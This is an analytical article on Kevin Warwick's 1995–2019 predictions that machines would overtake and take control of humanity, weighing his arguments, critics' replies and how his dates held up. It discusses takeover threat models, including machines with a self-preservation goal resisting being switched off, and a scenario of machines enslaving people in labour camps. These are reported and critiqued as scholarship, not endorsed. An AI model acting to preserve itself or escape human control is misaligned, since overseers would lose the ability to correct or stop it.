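# Kevin Warwick's dates for machines overtaking humans, and how they have held up

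## Who is Kevin Warwick, and why did he expect machines to take over?

Kevin Warwick, born in Coventry in 1954, is an English engineer whose field is cybernetics, the study of communication and control in people and machines. Since the mid-1990s he has argued that machines will match human intelligence, surpass it and then take control of human affairs. He or his publisher often gave years for these predictions, and some of those years have passed.

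Warwick left school at 16 for an apprenticeship at British Telecom, studied for his A levels in coffee breaks and lunch hours, and held a chair at the University of Reading by the age of 32, according to Swain's *The latest in silicon implants* (1998), a profile in Times Higher Education. His early research was on control systems that adjust their own settings. At Reading he and his assistants built the Seven Dwarfs, small wheeled robots that learned to move around a pen without bumping into things. He published a popular book, *March of the Machines*, in March 1997 and a slightly revised version, *In the Mind of the Machine*, in 1998. In 2000 he gave the Royal Institution's Christmas Lectures, a series for young people. He was an emeritus professor at both Reading and Coventry when Abram interviewed him for an archive of computing history (*Professor Kevin Warwick*, 2019).

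The wider public knows him for two implants. In August 1998 a doctor implanted a glass capsule about 22 millimetres long, with a radio transponder inside, in his upper left arm. For nine days, doors opened and lights came on as he walked around his department. In 2002 surgeons connected an array of 100 tiny electrodes to a nerve in his arm. Warwick (2016) recounts in *Transhumanism* that he used the array from New York to move a robotic hand in Reading and feel how hard it was gripping.

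Some of his colleagues disliked the attention he drew. Times Higher Education reported that some scientists called him a "buffoon" when the Royal Institution chose him. In *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, Colton (2000), writing with the committee of Britain's largest AI society, classed him with Roger Penrose, the Oxford mathematical physicist who holds that computers will never be intelligent. Colton thought both men used computing as astrologers use astronomy.

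### The argument of 1997

Warwick summarized his case in a Times Higher Education article, *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), the day after the book appeared. He claims that people dominate the earth because they are its most intelligent species. Strength and speed cannot be the reason, since many animals beat us at both. In an odd example, he says that if someone were born with a thousand times the normal human brainpower, ordinary people could drown this prodigy in the Thames and sleep soundly. He means that no rival to humanity will come from biology, but the example also shows that a superior mind without the means to act can lose to inferior ones. He later worded the premise more carefully in an interview from around the time of the first implant, Christopher's *Kevin Warwick*, where he attributed human dominance to intelligence "coupled with the power to do something about it".

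Warwick also claims that machine intelligence will pass ours because it is a different kind of intelligence. Machines may never think or be conscious as people are, but his argument does not require it. In Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999) he listed speed, memory, mathematics and logic as areas where computers already led, and pointed out that machines can sense ultrasound, infrared and X-rays. Machine intelligence can also spread across a network and keep growing, while a brain has little room to expand.

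Warwick answered the objection that a machine only does what its programmers tell it by pointing to one of the Reading robots, which learned to get around its pen and then trained a second robot in Buffalo, New York, over the internet. He called this a fairly simple demonstration. It shows that programmers need not specify every move, but it is weak evidence that this kind of learning will lead to general intelligence. Another Reading robot, built to follow Warwick around a half-marathon, set off in the wrong direction and fell over a kerb because sunlight had interfered with its infrared sensors.

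In Warwick's account, such machines take charge because their owners compete with one another. Intelligence alone would leave them as clever advisers. Andrew (1999), reviewing the revised book for the journal *Kybernetes* under the title *In the Mind of the Machine*, explains that Warwick saw the greatest threat in systems such as networks that trade directly on the stock market. These systems pursue goals, and they run without human checks for the sake of speed.

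Warwick makes a similar argument about the military in his article. A country builds a defence system that responds to an attack with missiles or pilotless aircraft without waiting for a human order. If the system is intelligent, it may decide to fire first, especially when the enemy has a similar system. The side with the more intelligent system wins, so each side has a reason to remove human control, which slows its system down.

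Warwick expected people to ask why the machines could not simply be switched off, and he had two answers. A country that turned off its defences in a conflict would be open to attack. The internet is too big to switch off, and people depend on it too heavily. He told Swain the same about the computers that run the stock market. Neither answer requires the machines to resist, because people would keep them running to avoid the harm of stopping them.

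That is a reasonable point about dependence, but it doesn't show that machines will take over. Nobody could switch off the internet in 1997 either, and it didn't control anyone. To reach that conclusion, Warwick also assumes, as Andrew points out, that the danger will come from machines with a goal of self-preservation, either because designers build it in, as they might with a cruise missile, or because it evolves.

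Warwick's last step is an analogy with how people treat other species. People farm, work and hunt the species they outthink, so he expects machines that outthink people to treat them the same way. The article mentions slavery, human farms and perhaps human pets. The book goes much further in a chapter set in 2050, from which Fehlinger (1999) copied long passages to a mailing list. In it, machines keep castrated labourers in camps, work them for almost 16 hours a day from the age of 12, and send most of them to an incinerator before they reach 30. The chapter is a scenario, which need not come with an estimate of its likelihood, and Andrew calls it a "worst-case" one.

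### Matching, surpassing and taking control

Warwick's predictions involve three different events. Machines match people when they do as well as people across the range of intellectual tasks, which is usually called human-level AI. They surpass people when they do clearly better. They take over when machines, not people, make the decisions that determine what happens to humanity, and people cannot reverse this. Warwick often moves from one event to another without distinguishing them. In his 1997 article, he describes machines reaching a level comparable to ours, then immediately writes, "At that time we must be ready to face a life of slavery".

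Warwick sometimes gave separate dates for machines matching human thinking and machines taking over. The Independent reported in 1995 that he expected a computer to match some human thinking abilities within 50 years, but machines to begin taking over only by the end of the 21st century, about half a century later.

In a 2019 interview, OpenMind's *In the future we will link our brains with artificial intelligence systems*, Warwick reasoned that human intelligence improves slowly, so AI will be far ahead within a few years of drawing level. But he does not think intelligence is one quantity, which makes both events harder to date than this suggests. According to Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines* (2000), a review of his book *QI*, he treats intelligence as multi-dimensional and subjective. Whitby (2000), a critic at the University of Sussex, likewise denies that people and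 machines sit on a single scale. If both are right, machines will pass people in arithmetic, conversation and practical judgement at different times, and anyone who forecasts a single year for "more intelligent than humans" has to specify which abilities count.

Takeover needs more than superior intelligence. The machines must be able to act on the world, through weapons, markets or people who follow their instructions, and must have some goal that control over people would serve. People must also be unable to take control back, or unwilling to accept the consequences of doing so. Machines might outthink people at everything without all of these conditions being met, so takeover could come much later or never. Warwick used the word more loosely when he suggested to Swain in 1998 that machines had in many ways taken over already, which is true only if heavy dependence counts as takeover.

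### Objections and replies

Andrew was broadly sympathetic to the book but complained that in most of it Warwick equates intelligence with the power to dominate. That definition makes "more intelligent machines will dominate us" true whatever happens, so the claim gives us no information about actual computers. A machine could beat people at every intellectual task and still not be "intelligent" in the sense the conclusion needs. Warwick can avoid this problem by using the version he gave Christopher, in which intelligence and power are separate. But then he has to explain how the machines get power, and the explanation has to be competition between firms and armies.

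Whitby makes the same point in *The supposed inevitability of robot domination* (2000), noting that the most intelligent people do not rule human societies. Warwick could reply that people differ far less from one another than species do, and that cows have never outwitted farmers. That is a fair reply, but Warwick's own example of the drowned prodigy counts against it, because there a vastly superior mind loses to ordinary people who hold the means of force.

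Whitby's other complaint, that writers on takeover forget to give the machines a motive, is harder to answer. Dominating humanity would take a great deal of effort, and it is unclear why a machine would bother. People may be projecting their own ambitions onto it. Warwick's answer is self-preservation, since a machine with that goal has a reason to stop people turning it off. In the OpenMind interview he also asked whether a far more intelligent AI would put up with control by people who make stupid decisions. That question assumes that the AI cares who is in control, which Whitby doubts. Self-preservation is a better reply, but it shows only that a motive could arise. Whitby grants that much, and in *The possibility of robot domination* (2000) he accepts that a takeover is logically possible but denies that intelligence is sufficient for power.

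John Durant, who reviewed *March of the Machines* for the *New Statesman* in April 1997, thought Warwick had the relationship between people and computers backwards. Computers are expressions of human power, Durant wrote, because we use them and they do not use us. This was true in 1997, and Warwick could accept it because his forecast concerned later machines. He could also question whether using computers keeps people in control of them. In a later interview, Mason's *Cyborg Experiments w/ Prof. Kevin Warwick*, he described people as deferring more and more to a networked intelligence that they do not understand. A bank that lets a program trade because its rivals do so is still using the program, but nobody at the bank decides the individual trades. The important question is whether the bank could take those decisions back without unacceptable losses.

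Two Russian scientists, V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva, replied to the book in the journal *Human Physiology* in 2000. They saw machines as extensions of human organs and argued that if some machines rebelled, people would use other machines against them. Andrew had made much the same point a year earlier. He wrote that Warwick had compared a machine with a lone brain but should have compared a breakaway group of machines with people and their loyal machines together, a comparison that makes takeover look less likely.

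This seems the best of the objections, because it could hold even if machines surpass us. Warwick's article suggests an answer. In his imagined war both sides have machines, and the people are pawns whichever side wins. If only machines are quick and clever enough to fight other machines, the winning side's machines will also make its decisions. The dispute is therefore about whether people can keep very capable machines reliably loyal. Medvedev and Aldasheva assumed that programmers would give machines human goals and that the occasional failure would be no worse than a human maniac. Warwick assumed that people would lose control, but his 1997 article does not show why they must.

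A former colleague from Reading rejected the argument at an earlier point. *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, a comment prompted by Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI, gives three reasons why no program will reproduce the whole human mind:

- Programs lack understanding. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument describes a system that answers questions about Chinese stories correctly and understands none of them.
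- Programs lack consciousness. If running a program were enough to produce it, then consciousness would be everywhere, even in a cup of tea.
- Programs lack mathematical insight, which Penrose argued is not a matter of computation at all.

Warwick told Christopher that the brain is a very complex network of cells with nothing magic about it, and that he did not believe it had uncomputable ingredients. His simpler reply to the first two reasons is that they do not matter here, because a machine that fires missiles or moves markets has the same effects whether or not it understands or feels anything. The third reason is different because it implies a limit on what programs can do, which can be tested against their performance in mathematics.

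The colleague nevertheless shares Warwick's fear of autonomous weapons, arguing that badly designed ones are stupid enough to escalate a conflict into catastrophe. Andrew also thought that harm short of takeover was more likely, for instance when people come to depend on machines that seem reliable until an unforeseen bug appears.

### The remedy: joining the machines

Warwick thought people might be able to prevent a takeover. The publisher's description of *March of the Machines* (Warwick, 1997) mentions a proposal for an anti-proliferation treaty for intelligent robots, like those for nuclear weapons. After his first implant, he instead put his hopes in becoming a cyborg, which he defines as a person with implanted technology that gives new abilities. According to the abstract of his lecture to the British Computer Society (BCS, 2001), people can stay in control of machines of any intelligence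 if the two are physically linked, because people could then use the machines' intelligence directly. He told Salon that it was "a race against time", and twenty years later he was still recommending the same course to OpenMind.

Warwick's forecast is therefore conditional, because he expects machines to take control only if people don't upgrade themselves first. This makes it harder to score, since a future without a takeover could mean that he was wrong or that people followed his advice. The problem hardly matters for the early dates, because very few people had followed it by then. When Mason interviewed him, Warwick said that about five or six paralysed patients had received the type of implant he tried in 2002, and all of them had it for therapy.

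It is also doubtful that the remedy would leave humanity in charge. In *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover* (2000), Whitby remarked, a little mischievously, that a takeover becomes more likely when technology is always with us, and that an implant is one of the best ways to keep it there. Warwick raises a similar worry in *Transhumanism*, where he asks whether enhanced people would become mere nodes on a machine network, and whether they would regard ordinary humans much as humans now regard cows.

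## What dates did he give between 1995 and 2000?

The dates attached to Warwick's predictions from this period range from 2002 to about 2100. They differ partly because they concern different events, and partly because reporters and publishers, rather than Warwick, worded most of them.

### Fifty years or fifteen

The earliest dates come from September 1995, when Warwick spoke at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Connor (1995), in *Machines 'could take over planet'*, reported for the *Independent* that a computer able to match "some of the thinking abilities of humans" would exist within 50 years (by 2045), and that an intelligent "life form" could begin to take over the planet by the end of the next century (about 2100). Between those dates, machines would learn to copy themselves and eventually surpass most people intellectually, but Connor gave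 no year for that.

The 2045 prediction is modest, since it covers only some abilities. The remarks Connor quoted directly are more cautious still, and none includes a year. Warwick told the meeting, "It would be crazy to say it can't happen," and "Even if we don't get there, we'll get bloody close."

Tech Monitor, a trade-press outlet, reported a much bolder version of Warwick's view, citing a *Daily Telegraph* story about a British Association meeting. In this version, robots could be as intelligent as humans within 15 years and could decide to destroy the human race soon after. The item doesn't give a year, so dating the deadline requires identifying the meeting.

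Warwick most likely made the 15-year claim in 1995, when he is known to have spoken on this theme. A year later the *Independent* carried a similar warning from the association's meeting, but Arthur (1996), in *Coming soon*, attributed it to Roland Burns of the University of Plymouth, who imagined an intelligent fridge getting rid of its owner to run the household more efficiently. In 1999 Warwick talked about a chip that would connect to his nerves, according to *Reports and Surveys*, a news column in the journal *Robotica*. The deadline was 2010 if he made the claim in 1995, or 2012 or 2013 if he made it at the 1997 or 1998 meeting.

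If both stories come from the 1995 meeting, two newspapers reported deadlines from it that were 35 years apart, with the shorter deadline attached to the larger claim. Someone may have misheard "fifty" as "fifteen", though there is no evidence of that. Tech Monitor was also repeating another paper's account, so the 15-year figure is weak evidence on its own.

### The book and its publisher

The best-known dates come from the blurb of *March of the Machines*, published in March 1997. According to the blurb, robots already had the brain power of insects, would have the brain power of cats within five years (by 2002), and would be more intelligent than humans in "ten to 50 years" (between 2007 and 2047). The range is very wide, but the blurb uses "will" where Warwick had said "possible" in 1995. Martin Robbins, writing for *Vice* in 2014, quoted these lines as an example of the extravagant claims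 that had given robots a bad name.

The publisher also wrote a shorter description of Warwick's book for booksellers, stating that robots "could be as intelligent as humans" in 10 years, or by 2007. On a generous reading, the two texts are consistent, with machines matching humans in 2007 and overtaking them during the following 40 years. But anyone who read only the description would have seen only the 2007 date.

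Publishers usually write this kind of copy, although authors often see it first, so it is unclear how far Warwick stood behind the numbers. He used none of them in his article for Times Higher Education that week, where he expected machines to reach a level comparable to ours at some point "in the not too distant future". The passage Swain quoted from the book, in which people become as outmoded as the dinosaurs, has no year either. Late in the book he wrote that "we will rapidly become merely an insignificant historical dot", again without giving a date.

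The ten-year date was gone by September 1998, when the publisher released the revised edition that Andrew reviewed. In describing that edition, the publisher wrote only that Warwick might soon have built robots more intelligent than humans "in some ways", a standard that pocket calculators already met.

Mark Bishop, the former Reading colleague who thinks no program will reproduce the whole human mind, later summarized the 1997 forecast in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* without giving any years. By his account, Warwick expected robots with the brain power of a cat soon, and machines as intelligent as humans soon after that. His summary is weak evidence of what Warwick's book contains, because its wording closely follows the publisher's description, including the mention of the Terminator.

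### The chapter set in 2050

One date is certainly Warwick's own. The second chapter of *In the Mind of the Machine*, which describes the labour camps, is titled "In the Year 2050". In that chapter, the machines use human labourers especially on rough ground and in awkward spaces, and give them orders in a very limited vocabulary, which is painfully slow by the machines' standards. The machines have trimmed the labourers' brains to remove anger, depression and abstract thought. According to Andrew, Warwick suggested in a later chapter that machines might also hunt people for sport and stage gladiatorial combats.

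It is unclear whether Warwick meant this as a forecast, but the details are best read as a scenario. Andrew put "worst-case" in quotation marks when he described the chapter, so the term may be Warwick's own, and Warwick had already described takeover as the worst outcome in his 1995 talk. The passages Fehlinger copied out read like a report from 2050, because they are in the present tense and contain no "could" or "might", but people often write fiction about the future that way.

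In 1995 Warwick apparently thought a takeover could begin by about 2100. By 1998 at the latest, he was willing to set a completed takeover in 2050. This suggests he had come to think one was possible by that year, but it doesn't show how likely he thought it was.

The year 2050 also appeared outside the book. Marshall, who interviewed Warwick for the magazine *Computing*, introduced him as predicting that humans "could be at the mercy of computers by 2050". The date of that interview is uncertain, but the prediction clearly describes a takeover. In the book, 2050 was the setting of a story with camps and brain surgery. Marshall's introduction leaves those out, so the date reads as a forecast, though a hedged one.

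The cryptographer Hal Finney objected to the chapter in October 1999, in a reply to Fehlinger on the mailing list. He agreed that such a future was possible but thought the chapter "smacks of racism", because it makes villains of machines as a group. Finney wrote that when people have been worked to death in camps, other people have always been responsible. He found it equally plausible that a human dictatorship would treat its victims this way, or that people would enslave intelligent machines and destroy them once they stopped being useful. He suggested replacing "machines" with the name of an ethnic group to see how irresponsible the prediction was.

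The charge of racism seems too strong. Warwick claimed only that machines might treat us as we treat other animals, not that they would be crueller than people. But Finney was right that the chapter describes one terrible future out of many without showing that it is more likely than the others. Each added detail also makes the story more vivid but less probable, because more things must happen exactly as described.

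Another reader of the thread Fehlinger joined passed on a review by Thomas Donaldson in *Cryonics* magazine. Donaldson called the takeover argument "almost laughable", for reasons much like Whitby's. He also expected people to merge with computers and so stay roughly level with them, whereas Warwick, by this account, expected machines to take over before that could happen.

### Twenty to thirty years

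The figure reported in the press had stabilized by the end of the decade. Salon reported in October 1999 that Warwick expected computer brains to have "roughly the same power, if not more" than human brains in 20 to 30 years, or between 2019 and 2029. "Power" is ambiguous, because a computer could match the brain's speed and memory and still be unable to do most of what people do.

Warwick was clearer in interviews from 2000, reported in Smith's article *Alas, mankind, we knew him …* (2001), where he expected computer intelligence to "eclipse" human intelligence within 20 to 30 years, so between 2020 and 2030. He told Smith that processing speeds were now doubling every year or so, faster than the 18 months of Moore's law, the industry's rule of thumb for the growth of computing power.

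Two reporters heard the same figure about a year apart, so it very probably came from Warwick. It is the best evidence of his view in these years on when machines would overtake us. In the sentence Salon quoted directly, however, he said only that intelligent machines would "more than likely at some point" surpass people.

### Why the dates disagree

Some of Warwick's dates differ because they refer to different events. Machines could surpass people in the 2020s and take over by 2050. His dates for machines matching people are harder to reconcile. "Within 50 years" sets only a latest date, so a machine built in 2010 would satisfy it. But someone who expected fully human-level robots by 2010 would probably not have allowed until 2045 for a computer with *some* human abilities.

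Hedges also make the predictions harder to refute. If robots "could" be as intelligent as humans in ten years, their absence in 2007 does not strictly refute the claim, because something can be possible and still not happen. Warwick hedged regularly when he spoke for himself. He told Christopher that something more intelligent and more powerful than us would "most likely" be in control, and he gave no date.

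Apart from the 2050 chapter, every date from this period comes in the words of a reporter, an editor, a publisher or a critic, so the most precise dates, such as 2007, are the ones we can least confidently attribute to Warwick. He still bears some responsibility for them. He gave the interviews, and Swain thought he clearly loved the publicity. Griffiths, who reviewed *QI* for Times Higher Education, wrote that he "hypes up his claims".

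### Moravec and Kurzweil

Two Americans were publishing similar dates at the time. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, explained how he reached his in *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993). He estimated that a computer needs a billion calculations per second to do the work of the human retina. For the whole brain he scaled this up to ten trillion, or about ten thousand supercomputers of the day. Calculating power had been growing a thousandfold every 20 years, and at that rate a ten-thousandfold gain takes about 27 years. Moravec allowed more time, predicting that hardware would match human intelligence in less than 50 years.

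He then set out four generations of robots, each with a decade of its own:

- reptile-class robots in 2000–2010, able to move around and handle objects
- mammal-class robots in 2010–2020, able to learn from their successes and failures
- primate-class robots in 2020–2030, able to simulate the world and rehearse tasks in advance
- human-class robots in 2030–2040, able to reason

Elon University's archive of old predictions lists a 1995 *Wired* article under a headline in which Moravec's robots are as smart as people by 2040 and then displace them as the dominant form of life.

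The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected faster progress. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's speed and memory by around 2020. He also predicted that by 2029 machines would routinely pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversing in text. *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left* (Casti, 1999), a review in *Nature* of Kurzweil's book and Moravec's latest, concluded that both men expected human dominance to end around the middle of the 21st century.

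Apart from 2007 and 2010, which were early, Warwick's dates were not unusual among these forecasts. His estimate of 20 to 30 years was close to Kurzweil's and about a decade earlier than Moravec's, and 2050 was a conventional date for the end of human dominance. His 1995 dates, as Connor reported them, were more cautious than either man's.

Smith wrote that Warwick and Moravec both expected computers to eclipse people in 20 to 30 years, which made the two men look closer than they were. Moravec had told him that robots had not yet reached the reptile stage and that the stages would be about a decade apart, which puts human-class robots well after 2030. The main difference between the two men was their attitude. Moravec thought people should "gracefully" bow out in favour of robots, which he saw as humanity's descendants, while Warwick wanted to prevent that by upgrading people.

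This agreement is weaker support for the dates than it looks, because all three men relied on the growth of computing power and would all be wrong if faster hardware did not bring intelligence on schedule. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* describes a conference on the world of 2050 where most of the panel expected computers to equal or exceed human reasoning within 50 years, but the conference took place at Moravec's university and the reporter called the panel "mostly true believers". Justin Rattner, who ran Intel's microprocessor research, was more doubtful. He told Smith that smarter-than-human machines were foreseeable, but recalled that people in the 1950s had expected flying cars by 2000.

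### The protest of December 2000

British AI researchers were less receptive, at least according to the committee that ran SSAISB, the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour. Colton and the committee published their protest on 21 December 2000 because they worried about what children would learn from Warwick's Christmas Lectures. They wrote that he probably would not tell the children that in their 50s they would be slaves of robots, but that he had "often repeated this claim". A ten-year-old in 2000 would be in their 50s during the 2040s, so the claim again implies a takeover by about 2050.

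The committee believed that most AI researchers did not share such predictions. It offered this as an opinion, without a survey, but its members were officers of the country's largest AI society and well placed to know what their colleagues thought. They did not argue that 2050 was too early, and they gave no date of their own because they deliberately avoided predicting the long-term future of AI. They preferred to work on automating particular tasks, such as proving theorems and finding protein structures.

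Warwick came closest to replying six days before the protest, in a Times Higher Education profile that covered earlier complaints about his selection. He was unfazed, and suggested it was arrogant to argue that humans would always be more intelligent than machines. This answered Penrose but not the committee, which also rejected Penrose's view. The committee complained that Warwick told the public stories of robot domination and that people took him for a spokesman for the field.

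### The dated statements compared

| Source | Claim | Whose words | Event | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connor, September 1995 | Computer matches some human thinking abilities within 50 years | Reporter | Partial matching | By 2045 |
| Connor, September 1995 | Machines could begin to take over by the end of the next century | Reporter | Start of takeover | By about 2100 |
| Tech Monitor, probably 1995 | Robots could be as intelligent as humans within 15 years, and could decide to destroy humanity soon after | Trade press, after the *Daily Telegraph* | Matching, then takeover | By 2010, if said in 1995 |
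| Blurb of *March of the Machines*, 1997 | Robots with the brain power of cats within five years | Publisher | None of the three | By 2002 |
| Blurb of *March of the Machines*, 1997 | Robots more intelligent than humans in ten to 50 years | Publisher | Surpassing | 2007–2047 |
| Description of Warwick's book, March 1997 | Robots could be as intelligent as humans in 10 years | Publisher | Matching | 2007 |
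| "In the Year 2050", in the 1998 edition | Machines keep people as labourers | Warwick, in a scenario | Takeover | 2050 |
| Marshall, date uncertain | Humans could be at the mercy of computers by 2050 | Magazine | Takeover | By 2050 |
| Salon, October 1999 | Computer brains as powerful as human brains, or more so, in 20 to 30 years | Reporter | Matching or surpassing | 2019–2029 |
| Smith, interviews from 2000 | Computer intelligence eclipses human intelligence in 20 to 30 years | Reporter | Surpassing | 2020–2030 |
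| Colton, December 2000 | Today's children will be slaves of robots in their 50s | Critics | Takeover | About 2040–2050 |

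## Did his dates change in later books and interviews?

After 2000, Warwick gave fewer dates, and his main ones hardly changed. In 2002 he set another scenario in 2050, this time with cyborgs in charge. In 2011 he called 2023 a plausible date for human-level AI. By 2019 he was describing the same dangers without giving a date.

### 2050 again, with cyborgs in charge

In the summer of 2002 Warwick published *I, Cyborg*, his account of the two implants. In a hostile review for the *Independent*, *I, Cyborg, by Kevin Warwick*, Arthur (2002) reported that the last chapter is written as if from 2050, when everyone is connected to the internet and living in "silicon-enhanced nirvana". *Merging Man and Machine*, a magazine profile from the same year, adds that cyborgs dominate this world. Their brains share a global network and a common super-intelligence, and just thinking of a crime can summon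 the network police.

In the 1998 chapter that Fehlinger copied out, machines ran the world of 2050 and kept people as labourers. Warwick can't have been forecasting both that and a world ruled by cyborgs for the same year. The two futures make more sense as branches of a conditional argument: machines rule if people stay as they are, and cyborgs rule if people upgrade. He described the earlier book in much this way to Mason in about 2017, saying it "was putting a scenario in 2050", something like fifty years ahead. That supports reading 2050 as a round date for a story, although he was recalling the book about 20 years later.

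Ordinary people do badly in both versions. The London Review of Books' *Short Cuts* quotes Warwick's warning that those who remain "mere humans are likely to become a sub-species". Green (2002), in *Why I'm not impressed with Professor Cyborg*, complained that the book ends with more ranting about the imminent enslavement of humanity. Presumably the nirvana Arthur describes is for people with implants, and the enslavement Green describes is for everyone else.

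Some accounts of Warwick's work have cyborgs as the future rulers, while others still have machines. He gave a talk in May 2002 called "When will Cyborgs rule the World?" (University of Sussex, 2002), but in the publisher's description of the American edition of *I, Cyborg* (Warwick, 2004), machines "eventually" make the important decisions. In Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters*, superintelligent machines occupy the highest rungs of society, and people must become cyborgs, through implants, to communicate with them.

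Warwick told the magazine that people who refused implants would be "some sort of subspecies", as cows are now. The Register's *Captain Cyborg plans to milk you, human scum* (2008) dates the remark to March 2008. He had made the same prediction in *I, Cyborg*, but he now seemed less troubled by it. Otto (2008), in *Dreaming of Cyborgs, Sex, and Catastrophe*, quotes an essay in which Warwick asks what the problem would be if humans were left behind as a subspecies. Four years later he told a Spanish interviewer that society would divide into cyborgs and the humans they left behind, and that he saw nothing bad in it, although the prospect of becoming an inferior species had been his reason for alarm in 1997.

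Otto objects that Warwick draws the line between people and cyborgs in the wrong place. Following the philosopher Andy Clark, he argues that people have always made tools part of their thinking, whether or not the tools are inside the body. If that is right, people might keep pace with machines without implants, and machines would not necessarily rule those who had none. Warwick could answer that speech and typing are too slow for people to keep up, which is why he wanted a direct connection to the brain.

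His timetable for that connection fell behind. In 2008 he hoped to have a sensor in his brain by 2015, although Charles Higgins, a neurobiologist at the University of Arizona, doubted that a doctor would implant one without a compelling medical reason. In June 2019 Warwick told Abram that brain-to-brain communication had not happened and that, as far as he knew, nobody had taken the enhancement experiments further. If his reasoning is right, the delay should have made a machine takeover more likely.

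### The 2011 interview

Warwick gave his clearest dated forecast from these years in an interview with Sander Olson. The interview took place in 2011, judging by a reference to the 2012 centenary of Alan Turing's birth. Warwick said that AI had progressed largely as he had predicted. He called 2023 plausible for human-level AI and expected humans to be in a "terrible situation" a couple of decades later.

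Adding 20 years to 2023 puts the terrible situation in about 2043. His wording on the timing is loose enough to cover roughly 2038 to 2048, so the forecast is hardly different from the 2050 date he gave in the 1990s. A terrible situation also may not mean a completed takeover, since people could be in serious trouble and still have some chance of regaining control. In that case, the takeover itself might come closer to 2050.

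The date for human-level AI had not moved later either. Around 2000, reporters wrote that Warwick expected machines to match or overtake people between 2019 and 2030, and 2023 falls within that range. The wait he predicted had therefore shrunk from 20 or 30 years to 12. He had not kept the event 20 years away, as forecasters can do to avoid being proved wrong. Still, "plausible" is weaker than "likely", and Warwick could have called 2023 plausible while thinking a later date, such as 2035, more so.

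Warwick's predicted gap between machines matching people and machines ruling them shrank. In the 1995 report it was about half a century, counting only to the start of a takeover. By 2011 it was a couple of decades. He later said that AI would far surpass people within a few years of matching them, which would leave people more than a decade to respond while machines could outthink them but did not yet rule them.

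He was generous to himself in claiming that AI had developed as he predicted, since his publisher's dates of 2002 for cat-level robots and 2007 for human-level ones had already proved wrong. The claim is more accurate for his general prediction that people would hand decisions to machines. He told Imanol R.H. (2012), in *Cíborgs. Entrevista con Kevin Warwick*, that machines decided and carried out almost all of London's financial transactions, while the staff sat in front of five or six screens and served the machines. Even if he exaggerated the share, automated trading had become normal.

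### The Turing test forecast

Warwick also told Olson that a machine would pass the Turing test within a couple of years, or by about 2013. He repeated the forecast to Richards, an editor at the British Computer Society, expecting a pass "in the next year or two". He was in a position to help it come true because he helped organize Turing tests. Cambridge University Press lists him as a co-organizer of tests in 2008, 2012 and 2014, and as one of the hidden humans whose conversation the judges compared with a machine's in 2012.

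At a Turing test event held at the Royal Society in London in 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 33% of the judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. The organizers had set the pass mark at 30% and announced that a machine had passed the test for the first time.

Critics disputed the 30% pass mark. It comes from a 1950 paper in which Turing predicted that in about 50 years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. He did not say that fooling 30% of judges would show that a machine could think. Critics also pointed out that posing as a boy writing in his second language gave the machine an excuse for clumsy English and for not knowing much.

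Warwick defended the character when he spoke to Abram, saying that any human in the test is a particular person and that Turing himself had thought it better for the machine to play one. This is reasonable up to a point, but an ignorant child is much easier for a program to play than a well-read adult. Warwick conceded that the machine had passed only "just about", and that the result also depends on how good the judges are and how the human competitors express themselves.

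Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, applied a stricter standard in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Judges who could not tell them apart would choose the machine about half the time. The judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a young, introverted person familiar with internet slang, and 36% of the time without that character.

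That 36% would have been a pass in 2014. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23% in the same study, so the 30% pass mark is not far above what a very crude program can achieve. The results also partly support Warwick, because they show how much a well-chosen character helps even a very capable model.

By Warwick's own standard, machines passed the Turing test about a year later than he forecast, and by Jones and Bergen's standard, about 12 years later than he forecast. Neither result shows when machines match people in general. Warwick told Abram that the Turing test was a nice test of conversation "but nothing more", and that a test of human-level intelligence would have to be much harder.

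### Fewer years, more certainty

In other interviews from this period, Warwick was reluctant to say when machines would take control. The Engineer's *Cyborg pioneer Professor Kevin Warwick*, an undated profile from his later years at Reading, reports that he was again "somewhat evasive" about when his robotic future would arrive. The interviewer suspected that long experience with the media had made him wary of giving a timeframe. Warwick did say that the dangers of a *Terminator* scenario were real.

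Warwick also admitted in that interview that getting a reaction was a factor in his work. He said a "little bit confrontational" remark could get people arguing in the pub, and that he was more pleased by coverage in the *Sun* or the *Mirror* than in *The Times*. This is a reason to be careful with his boldest statements from the 1990s, though he could have exaggerated for effect and still believed the basic claim.

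He kept warning about intelligent machines without giving years. Around 2010, Gizmodo's *Watch an Interview With the World's First Cyborg* quoted him as saying that "someday" people would switch on a machine and be unable to switch it off. In 2012 he told Imanol R.H. that if intelligent machines acted independently of humans, he could see no outcome except catastrophe, and that it was only a matter of time. He thought a future with cyborgs would be different.

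The 2012 statement is more confident than anything Connor quoted from Warwick in 1995. It is also much harder to test, because it has no deadline such as 2043 and so can never be proved wrong.

### A brain the size of ours

Warwick was less cautious about dates in his own research. From 2007 he worked on small wheeled robots controlled by rat neurons, which his team grew in a dish and connected to the robots' sensors. He told The Engineer that he wanted robots with millions of human neurons in the laboratory within four or five years. AZoRobotics' *Cybernetics Professor Predicts Future of Brain-Bots* reported his prediction that robots with human brains could be in our homes within ten years. He made that prediction before he left Reading in 2014, so the deadline passed by 2024 at the latest, and no such robots are in our homes.

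According to BBVA OpenMind, Warwick also estimated in 2013 that it might be possible within 10 to 15 years, between 2023 and 2028, to build a robot with a brain the same size as a human brain. When the magazine asked him in 2019 whether 2025 was still achievable, he replied that nobody had yet built such a brain, "either biologically or technologically". He talked about the commercial progress of AI but gave no new date.

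This forecast is about brain size, which is not the same as intelligence. Elephants have larger brains than people. A dish with as many neurons as a human brain would still lack the brain's structure and the years of experience that shape it. A computer program, meanwhile, might match people at every intellectual task without containing anything that corresponds to a neuron. No robot had a human-sized brain in 2025, but the existence of one wouldn't have settled whether machines had caught up with us, and its absence doesn't either.

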